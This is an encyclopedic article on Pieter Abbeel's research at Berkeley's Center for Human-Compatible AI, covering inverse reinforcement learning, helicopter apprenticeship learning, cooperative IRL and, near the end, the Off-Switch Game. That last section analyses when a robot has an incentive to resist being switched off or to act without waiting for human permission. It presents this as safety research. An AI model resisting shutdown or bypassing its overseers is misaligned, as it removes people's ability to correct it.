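# Pieter Abbeel at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016 to 2021

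## Abbeel's earlier research and the founding of the center

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, studies value alignment, the problem of making a machine's objective match what people want. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, launched the center in August 2016 and led it. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist already known for teaching machines from human demonstrations, joined as one of several co-principal investigators, the senior researchers responsible for a funded project.

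Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that had made the risks of advanced AI a major priority for 2016. Its grant page, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, lists $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell thought the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year if fully funded, and later about $7 million a year, so the grant covered only part of what he thought it could use. He also had roughly $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, and smaller sums from the Future of Life Institute and the US defense research agency DARPA, but most of that money was already allocated. Open Philanthropy's staff estimated a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field.

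The grant page lists seven "co-Principal Investigators and collaborators" under Russell: Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. The page does not distinguish the co-principal investigators from the collaborators, but TerraSwarm (2016), a research program that funded some of Abbeel's other work, named all seven as co-principal investigators when it announced his appointment.

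Abbeel was a founding principal investigator, but the title is little evidence of how much he did. Russell directed the center, and he was the one Open Philanthropy wanted to back, because its staff knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who seemed more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI. They described no separate duties or share of the budget for any of the other seven investigators. Abbeel also had other commitments, including a TerraSwarm project called the Human Intranet.

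The list of possible research topics better shows why he belonged there. It opens with value alignment through methods such as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means working out what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave, using sources such as text and video. The remaining topics are broader: objectives that rest on half-defined terms such as "health" and "death", the structure of human values given that people are inconsistent and have limited computational ability, and conceptual questions such as trade-offs between people. IRL is the only technique on the list. Russell had posed the IRL problem, and Abbeel had co-developed one of the best-known algorithms for it. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) uses a new paper by Russell, Abbeel and two others, on a cooperative form of IRL, as an example of the center's kind of research.

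### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the older problem of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of choices. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total reward: the reward now, plus γ times the next one, plus γ² times the one after, and so on. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with a high value, and somebody has to write down the reward function before the search can start.

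In 1998, Russell proposed the inverse, which is to infer an agent's reward function by observing its actions. An article on LessWrong, an online forum, describes two of his motives. First, the reward functions of humans and animals can't be read directly, so inferring them from behavior might be the only way to learn them. Second, a machine that is learning a task from a demonstrator might benefit from learning the demonstrator's reward function first.

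Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived three algorithms and ran into a problem they called degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions all make the same behavior optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behavior, since every policy then does equally well. They chose among the candidates by a rule of thumb, preferring a reward that separated the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. This rule selected a reward, but not necessarily the demonstrator's real one.

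### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel took up the problem at Stanford with Andrew Ng. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane, distance from pedestrians and other factors. Abbeel and Ng admitted that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down how much weight each factor should get. They reported that in practice engineers adjusted reward functions by hand until the behavior looked right. Replaying an expert's path would not work on a highway, because the traffic is different each time.

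They avoided degeneracy by aiming for a machine that performs about as well as the expert, instead of trying to find the true reward. They proved that this takes less information.

The method needs a list of k features of a state, each with a value between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right lane or whether it has just hit something. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features:

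R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The designer knows the features φ but not the weights w. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which also keeps the length of the vector w at 1 or below. Now take any policy π and add up each feature over time, with the usual discounting. The averages of these totals are the policy's feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

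Because the reward is linear, the value of the policy is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same k totals therefore have the same value under any reward of this form, even if they behave differently from moment to moment.

The gap in value between expert and learner is w · (μ_expert − μ_learner), which is at most the length of w times the length of μ_expert − μ_learner. The length of w is at most 1. So if the learner's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, the learner's value is also within ε of the expert's, whatever the weights are.

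Suppose there are two features, being in the right lane and being in the middle lane, and γ is 0.9, so no feature's total can exceed 10. The expert's feature expectations are (6, 2) and the learner's are (5.9, 2.1). The difference is (0.1, −0.1), which has a length of √0.02, or about 0.14. No weight vector of length 1 or less can make their total rewards differ by more than that, and under Abbeel and Ng's tighter limit on the weights, the difference is at most 0.1. An expert who cares only about the right lane, with weights (1, 0), would find the learner worse by 0.1. One who likes both lanes equally would find no difference. The totals do not determine which preferences the expert has, but the learner does about as well as the expert under either.

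What remains is to find a policy whose totals are close enough. The algorithm does so in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Guess a reward: find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the guessed reward, compute its feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

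Each guess is the reward on which the policies collected so far do worst compared with the expert, and the next policy is chosen to do better on that reward. Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classification method, uses to separate two groups of points. Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler version based on projecting a point onto a line, which converged slightly faster in their tests.

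When the loop stops, at least one policy in the collection performs within ε of the expert under the true weights, but nobody knows which one because the weights are unknown. A person can inspect the policies and choose one, and a small extension of the method limits the number to inspect to k + 1. Alternatively, the machine can pick a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average totals within ε of the expert's.

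Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

The bound on the number of iterations grows a little faster than the number of features and with the inverse square of the tolerance. It does not depend on the number of states, although each reinforcement learning step takes more computation when the state space is large. A second theorem shows that (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. This number is conservative. With 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value and 95% confidence, it comes to about 19,000 demonstrations.

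In the experiments, the learner needed far fewer trajectories. The first experiment used an agent moving on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 regions and gave each a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward. The learner performed nearly as well as the expert after a few sampled trajectories. A rival method that repeated the expert's action in familiar squares and moved at random elsewhere needed many more, and two others that used one fixed rule per region never performed as well. The test conditions were favorable because the expert was optimal and the reward was an exact weighted sum of the 64 region features.

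The second experiment used a simulated highway where the learner's car travelled at 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other cars. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. The lane figures below can be read as shares of driving time.

| Driving style | Collisions: driver | Collisions: learner | Right lane: driver | Right lane: learner | Inferred weight on collisions |
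|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.5983 | 0.6041 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.4700 | 0.5759 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7058 | 0.7447 | −0.1056 |
| Off-road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.2908 | 0.2666 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0094 |

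The inferred weights make sense, though the theory gives no guarantees about them. They are negative for the drivers who avoided collisions, positive for those who sought them, and close to zero for the one who ignored them. Nobody had written down a true reward for these styles, so Abbeel and Ng could judge the results only by eye, and they also chose each final policy by inspection after 30 rounds. The method reproduced the driver who aimed at other cars about as readily as the one who avoided them, and it does not evaluate whether the expert's objective is good.

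Abbeel and Ng stressed that the list of features was the weak point. If the true reward is only roughly a weighted sum of the features, the loss is proportional to the error, but someone still has to think of the features, and they left automatic selection as an open problem. That problem has lasted, and *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) says that researchers still often adopt the 2004 setup and that choosing the features can be far from trivial. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) describes the methods that developed from the 2004 work. Maximum-entropy IRL still matched feature expectations, and chose the most random of all the matching distributions of behavior. Guided Cost Learning then replaced the hand-picked features with neural networks, and a method called GAIL matched how often the expert and the learner take each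 action in each state.

### Helicopters

Abbeel next tested his methods on real machines, working with Ng, Adam Coates and others to teach radio-controlled helicopters to fly aerobatics from demonstrations. The project's Stanford page dates the group's first autonomous flips, rolls and funnels to November 2006 and its first complete airshow to November 2007. The earliest engine-off landing listed there is from May 2008, the month Abbeel defended his doctorate.

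In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2007), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues reported four maneuvers that no computer had flown on a real helicopter before: a forward flip, a sideways roll at low speed, and two funnels, which are fast circles flown sideways with either the tail or the nose pointing at the center. A pilot's flights supplied the data for a dynamics model, which predicts how the helicopter will accelerate from its current motion and control positions. Five minutes of flying provided enough data for the flips and rolls. The pilot's flights also guided the choice of reward function, which had 24 features, mostly squared errors in position, speed and orientation and penalties on abrupt control movements.

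The 2004 algorithm was hard to use here because the intermediate weights it produced were often unsafe to fly. A bad intermediate policy is harmless in a simulator but can wreck a 13-pound helicopter. So the group set the weights by hand, loosely following the algorithm, by raising or lowering those for the features on which the helicopter's flight differed most from the pilot's. Their first flip controller oscillated and the pilot's flips did not, so they increased the penalty on rapid changes in the controls, which gave them the final version.

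When flying funnels, the helicopter kept to its path for twelve circuits with a typical error of 1.5 meters in position and 15 degrees in heading. Expert pilots can hold that accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

The group repeatedly failed to write out a path by hand for the tic-toc, a harder maneuver in which the helicopter hangs tail-down and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, instead inferred the path from the pilot's flights. He flew each maneuver about ten times, and they kept the best five or so. No single flight was perfect, but the errors differed from flight to flight. The algorithm treated each flight as a noisy copy of one intended trajectory, stretched or squeezed in time, and alternated between estimating that trajectory and aligning the flights with it.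 A plain average would not have worked because the pilot's speed varied between attempts and the average of several paths may be one that no helicopter can fly.

The aligned flights also improved the dynamics model, whose predictions of vertical acceleration in violent maneuvers had been off by as much as three times the acceleration of gravity. The reward function, which penalized distance from the target trajectory, now needed little tuning because a fairly wide range of weights worked.

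With this method the group could teach the helicopter a new maneuver in less than an hour. On the first autonomous run of one airshow, its root mean square distance from the target was 3.29 meters. This fell to 1.75 meters after the group updated the model with data from the helicopter's own flights. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations. The helicopter also made 25 landings with the engine off, all of them gentle and without damage.

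The helicopter work is weaker evidence for IRL than its reputation might suggest. In 2007 people set the reward weights, and by 2010 the task was mainly to infer a trajectory, which Abbeel and colleagues themselves distinguished from inferring a reward. The later work does show that a machine can recover what a skilled person meant to do from several attempts that all fell short of it.

### An expert with no audience

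This earlier work depended on a competent demonstrator. The 2004 guarantee is that the learner does nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standard, so the learner will be clumsy if the expert is. Abbeel and Ng did not require perfection, and the helicopter group produced clean flights from flawed demonstrations, but the flaws were small and varied, and the pilot was exceptional. A center for value alignment would need methods that could learn from ordinary people, whose inconsistency was on its list of research topics from the start. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that IRL still typically assumes a single optimal demonstrator. They propose using several imperfect demonstrators, setting an upper limit on how far each falls short, and keeping only the rewards consistent with all of them, though someone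 still has to supply the limits.

The method also assumes that the expert acts as if no learner were watching. It uses the expert's totals as the measure of what the expert wants, so anything done for the learner's benefit counts as a preference. If the driver with feature expectations of (6, 2) has true weights of (0.9, 0.1), her normal driving is worth 5.6. Suppose she knows that a machine is observing her and spends extra time in the middle lane to show that it is safe, which changes her totals to (4, 4). A learner that matches those totals copies her demonstration instead of her normal driving and collects only 4.0.

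People change their behavior when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, work first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked some participants to reach a goal on a small grid and others to show a partner which of three goals held the reward. For two of the goals, those who were teaching took a route that set the true goal apart from its neighbors 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 times for the others. In a second experiment, with colored tiles that were either safe or penalized, the teachers wandered across safe colors and looped back over them, which would make no sense if they were only trying to reach the goal. Yet a standard IRL algorithm with no model of teaching learned better from these detours than from efficient routes.

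So an expert who adjusts their behavior for an audience can mislead a learner, as the driver does, or help it, as the teachers on the grid did. The 2004 analysis does not account for this difference. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Abbeel co-wrote as the center was starting, used the name "demonstration-by-expert" for the assumption that the expert acts without regard to the learner. The paper recast apprenticeship learning as a game in which the human has a reason to teach.

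## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016)

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which a human and a robot share the human's reward function, which only the human knows. The paper that introduced it went online in June 2016, two months before the center's launch, and a later version lists the center among its funders. Abbeel wrote the paper with Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and the first author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley.

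Abbeel was one of Hadfield-Menell's advisors. Filan (2021), who interviewed Hadfield-Menell for a podcast near the end of his doctorate, introduced him as a student of Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. In his thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) listed Russell and Dragan as co-chairs of his committee and Abbeel as a member, but thanked all three as advisors. He credited Russell with teaching him careful research and Dragan with teaching him experimental rigor. He thanked Abbeel for the chance to develop as a mentor and for pushing him beyond his "research comfort zone". He didn't connect Abbeel with any particular idea in the CIRL paper in these acknowledgments.

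### Coffee and teaching

A robot that watches someone in the morning can learn by ordinary IRL that the person wants coffee. If it then adopts the inferred reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was easy to fix by always having the robot maximize the human's reward. The robot would then make the coffee while the person is still washing, and learning more about the person's reward should only make it better at maximizing that reward.

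Their other objection, to the assumption that the expert acts as if alone, was harder to deal with. Making a cup of coffee efficiently in front of a passive robot is a poor way to teach it. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is. The robot might ask what a button does, or try making a cup under guidance. The standard IRL framework does not allow for these interactions.

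### The game

A CIRL game extends the Markov decision process to two players, each with their own set of actions. The next state depends on what both of them do. The other changes are:

- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what the human wants
- a reward function that depends on θ as well as on the state and both actions, and pays both players the same amount
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know

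The human sees θ at the start and the robot never does. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. θ stays the same throughout.

Because the players share the reward, they need no separate incentive to teach or to learn. A human who gives up a little reward now to inform the robot can gain more later from better help. An earlier model of assistance by Fern and others also had a hidden goal but treated the human as part of the environment, so it left out the human's reason to teach. The same four authors later used a small CIRL game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off.

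### Reducing two players to one

Planning for two players with different information is usually very hard, because each must reason about what the other has seen and will conclude from it. In the general case, the computation can grow doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that CIRL is easier, because the only private information is θ.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "if you want soup, add tomatoes; if you want a sandwich, wait". The human looks up their own θ in the rule and acts. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies this way, so finding the best pair becomes a problem for a single decision maker who doesn't know θ, which is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).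 The POMDP has one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a value of θ.

The coordinator chose the rule, so it knows what each human action reveals about θ. If soup and a sandwich are equally likely at first and the human adds tomatoes, the probability of soup rises to 1. In general, the new probability of each θ is proportional to its old probability times the chance that the rule prescribes the observed action for that θ. The future depends only on the visible state, θ and the players' later actions, so the robot only has to remember the current probability of each θ. There is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and these probabilities.

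The reduced problem can still be large, because each rule must specify a human action for every possible θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a kitchen where a human and a robot prepare a meal together, but only the human knows which meal. With two ingredients, each player has three actions: add one, add the other or wait. The coordinator has 3² × 3 = 27 options at each step if there are two possible recipes, and 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 if there are six.

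Malik and colleagues removed this growth. The human knows θ, so for any plan the robot might follow, the algorithm can compute the human's best action directly instead of trying every rule. It then has to search only the robot's three actions. With three recipes, the solution time fell from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six in 0.3 seconds. The new method also works for a human who makes mistakes, if the robot has a model of how the value of each action affects the human's choices. Russell, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell were co-authors, but Abbeel was not.

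### Apprenticeship learning as a special case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described Abbeel's apprenticeship learning as a CIRL game with two phases. In the learning phase, the human and the robot take turns acting. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone and learns nothing more about θ, so its best policy is to maximize reward as if θ equaled its average under the robot's belief.

If the human acts as an expert who ignores the robot, the robot's best response is to use IRL to infer which values of θ fit the demonstration, and to act on their average. But the human's best response to that robot may be to stop behaving like an expert. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves this with a game about office supplies.

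The human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot at first considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. An expert human makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, so a robot that sees two staples puts the average θ at 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, which it values at 67.5, compared with 50 for making 50 of each. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

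At θ = 0.49 the human slightly prefers staples, and the two demonstrations lead to these results:

| Human makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples (expert) | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each (teaching) | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. For any θ below 0.5, making one of each yields a total of 1 + 50 = 51, and making two staples yields 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). These totals are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the corresponding value for paperclips is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values the human should make one of each, whereas an expert would do so only at exactly 0.5.

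The robot has no reason to change its responses once it knows that the human is teaching. Two staples now mean that θ is below 41/92, which still favors staples, and one of each means that θ is in the middle range, with an average of 0.5. Neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

The theorem shows only that such games exist, and the average gain in this one is tiny. If all values of θ are equally likely, teaching raises the average total from 69 to about 69.3. Outside the middle range, the expert's demonstration already leads to the better total, so teaching gains nothing.

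### The navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in a simulation where it could help more. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and then the robot starts from a random position and acts alone. The reward is a weighted sum of features that depend on how close a square is to known points. Only the human knows the weights, and the robot estimates them with maximum-entropy IRL.

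The simulated expert collected as much reward as possible. The simulated teacher chose the path τ that maximized

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) is the path's feature totals, so the first term is the reward along the path. φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect from someone with weights θ, so the second term penalizes a misleading path. η sets how heavily the teacher weighs this penalty. In one example with two areas of high reward, the teacher visited both, but the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, and the robot learned little about the rest of the grid.

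The researchers sampled 500 sets of weights and compared expert and instructive demonstrations with 3 features and with 10. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. They also measured how far the estimated reward function was from the true one, and how much the two differed in the behavior they implied. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, with p-values below 0.0001. On the two secondary measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features, which the researchers took as a sign that fewer features are easier to teach.

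A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot assumed the human to be. Regret was lowest when the assumption was between random and perfect behavior. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behavior can't distinguish between the many rewards that would produce the same path.

No people took part, and the simulated teacher knew how the robot would interpret its path. The experiment therefore measures what a well-informed teacher could gain. The grid experiments of Ho and colleagues are better evidence of whether people teach this way.

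### Agreeing beforehand

The optimal pair of policies assumes that the human and the robot agreed on them before the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said that programming both players this way is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they thought the solution might help train people as teachers. They left the problem of how two independent players reach compatible policies to later work.

A difficulty with CIRL is that an action has no fixed meaning. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) gives the example of a human who presses a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to request blue is natural, but pressing blue to request red works equally well if both players expect it. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a person could similarly use moves in a maze as an arbitrary code for their preferences. Such a code can carry far more information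 than a normal demonstration, but there is no limit to how badly the robot may do if it decodes the message wrongly. Imitation is less informative but more robust, because it requires only that people roughly do what they want.

Fisac and colleagues replaced the perfectly rational human with one who usually, but not always, picks the better action and who chooses with the robot's learning in mind, and the robot interprets the human's actions accordingly. In a simulated kitchen with four recipes, the human and robot made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard IRL. When the simulated human was very erratic, the success rates fell to 29% and 24%. The robot had the correct model of the human in these tests, and its advantage over standard IRL depends on that.

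*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) examines what happens when the robot's model of the human is wrong. It proves that a robot that expects teaching does worse with a human who isn't teaching than an ordinary IRL robot does with a human who is teaching. This is a reason to have the robot interpret actions literally if designers don't know which kind of human it will meet.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defended the robot that expects teaching. In their example, a human and then a robot each add one block to a stack of two. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A a fifth of the time. A human who wants B and ignores the robot places the first block at the side half the time. A literal robot that sees a block at the side therefore raises the probability of A only from 1/5 to 1/3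 and finishes B, so the human has no way to get A.

A robot that expects teaching assumes that a human who wants B will put the first block on top, since nobody who wants A would do that. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean A. It always builds the right shape with a human who teaches, but if the human ignores the robot, it builds the wrong shape half the time that the human wants B, so it succeeds only 60% of the time. The literal robot always builds B and is right 80% of the time. The argument for the robot that expects teaching is that the human can always get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start.

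Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also showed that some games of this kind can be solved exactly and quickly, in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. This requires that each goal have its own action and that signaling not reduce the reward. The office supplies game doesn't meet the second condition, because the human at θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward to teach.

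CIRL also assumes that the human knows θ from the start. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that this depends on what θ stands for. If it means what a person would want after full reflection, it may be stable, but its connection to their behavior could be very complicated. If it means what they feel like today, their behavior is a better guide, but θ changes. He later worked with Lawrence Chan and others on a version in which the human learns what they like by trying things.

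### Larger games

For years researchers solved only very small assistance games, the broader class that includes CIRL. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell and Dragan co-wrote, studied a much larger one set in a version of the building game Minecraft. The human and the assistant build a house, but only the human can see the plan. Both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals.

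PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, produced assistants that barely helped. An untrained assistant gets most of its changes wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead extended AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Their network also predicts what the house will look like and what the human will do next, which lets the assistant plan without knowing the goal.

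With this assistant, a simulated human needed 179 building actions instead of 245, and the assistant built about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper saved only about 4 actions. In a study, 16 participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that the new assistant removed similar wrong blocks after they had removed one or two themselves.

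This method fixes the human's strategy, so the human and the assistant don't need a prior agreement. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, combined a model of their behavior with planning to simulate a human, and trained the assistant to respond to that simulated human. Unlike the human in an optimal CIRL pair, the simulated human doesn't adapt its teaching to this particular assistant. The experiment is strong evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal while helping with it, but it doesn't test whether a human and a machine can arrive at an optimal pair of strategies together.

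Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training chatbots in the same way, with messages as the actions and the user's task as θ. The possible goals are then hard to list in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes an agent that uses a language model to propose goals from the conversation, judge which are more likely, and drop those that no longer apply. This is relevant to a weakness Hadfield-Menell stressed to Filan, which is that many failures come from features missing from the robot's set of possible rewards.

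The most direct reply to the problem of prior agreement came from Berkeley in July 2026. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell again co-authored, studies a human and an assistant who learn separately over many rounds. In each round the human sees a preference and acts, and the assistant sees only the action before it responds. The human's algorithm computes a plan for both players, follows the human's half and changes the plan rarely enough for the assistant to adapt.

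Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that over many rounds the average reward reaches at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have received. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized solution, which most computer scientists doubt. The players can therefore do without an agreement, but with a weaker guarantee.

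The human must still follow a prescribed learning algorithm, though, and the assistant sees the reward after every round. Seeing the reward makes the assistant's problem easier than the one in the 2016 CIRL game, where the robot could learn only from states and actions.

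## The Off-Switch Game and Inverse Reward Design (2016 to 2017)

A robot in a CIRL game starts out unsure what the human wants. Abbeel, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell next studied whether this uncertainty could make a machine safer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. It went online in November 2016 and appeared at the AI conference IJCAI in 2017. Later that year, the four and Smitha Milli of Berkeley described a robot that treats the reward function its designer wrote as possibly wrong. Both papers acknowledge funding from the center and list OpenAI among Abbeel's affiliations.

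### Waiting for the human

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping control of intelligent machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. Russell objected that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot can't achieve its goal once it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that Russell kept meeting AI researchers who didn't recognize this, and that the group wrote the paper partly to convince them. He said it didn't really work because those researchers moved on to other concerns.

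The paper also built on research into corrigibility, the property of a machine that lets people correct it or shut it down. Soares and others had tried adding a term to a robot's reward function so that it would accept shutdown. At best, this made the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

In the off-switch game, the robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

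- act at once and bypass the human, which yields U
- propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0
- switch itself off, which yields 0

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot gains 4 by waiting rather than acting at once, which is the expected harm the human prevents.

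More generally, a robot that decides alone can get the larger of E[U] and 0. If it waits for a rational human, it gets E[max(U, 0)], which is never smaller. It is strictly larger whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure the action is good. The human's choice reveals whether U is positive, and free information can't make a well-made decision worse.

The result depends on the link between the human's choice and U. If the switch were pressed at random, waiting would only be a mixture of acting and being off. In the example, waiting would be worth 2 if the switch were pressed at random half the time.

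The robot's incentive to defer to the human also depends on its uncertainty about the objective. A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and at most 10 by waiting, so any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the human. Uncertainty about the state of the world does not provide the same incentive to defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the earlier results on shutdown resistance to agents that maximize a given reward without being able to fully observe their surroundings.

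### Human error and excessive doubt

If the human decides correctly with probability q, waiting in the example is worth 0.8 × 10 × q − 0.2 × 20 × (1 − q) = 12q − 4. Acting is still worth 4, so the robot bypasses the human once q falls below two thirds. People would sometimes want the robot to do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

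Their own model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how erratic the human is. As β approaches 0 the human becomes rational, and as it grows the decision approaches a coin toss. With β = 10, the human allows the +10 action 73% of the time and the −20 action 12% of the time, so waiting is worth about 5.4. With β = 20, these figures are 62% and 27%. Waiting is then worth only 3.9, and the robot acts without permission.

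If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

π′ is the slope of π, so E[π′(U)] measures how strongly the human's decisions respond to the value of the action. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and |μ|Pr(C) is what the robot would lose if such interventions came at random. A confident robot with an erratic human should therefore decide alone, and an unsure robot with a competent human should wait. If μ is 0, the robot has no best guess to lose, so waiting is best even with a very erratic human, as long as better actions are at least slightly more likely to get permission.

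An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect of extra uncertainty in a simulation where the robot received a noisy signal of a customer's preferences and the designer could make it give the signal too little weight. The extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it worse at picking an action to propose. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

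### Relaxing the assumptions

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues objected that normal distributions and this error curve are often unrealistic. They showed that for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's best choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case.

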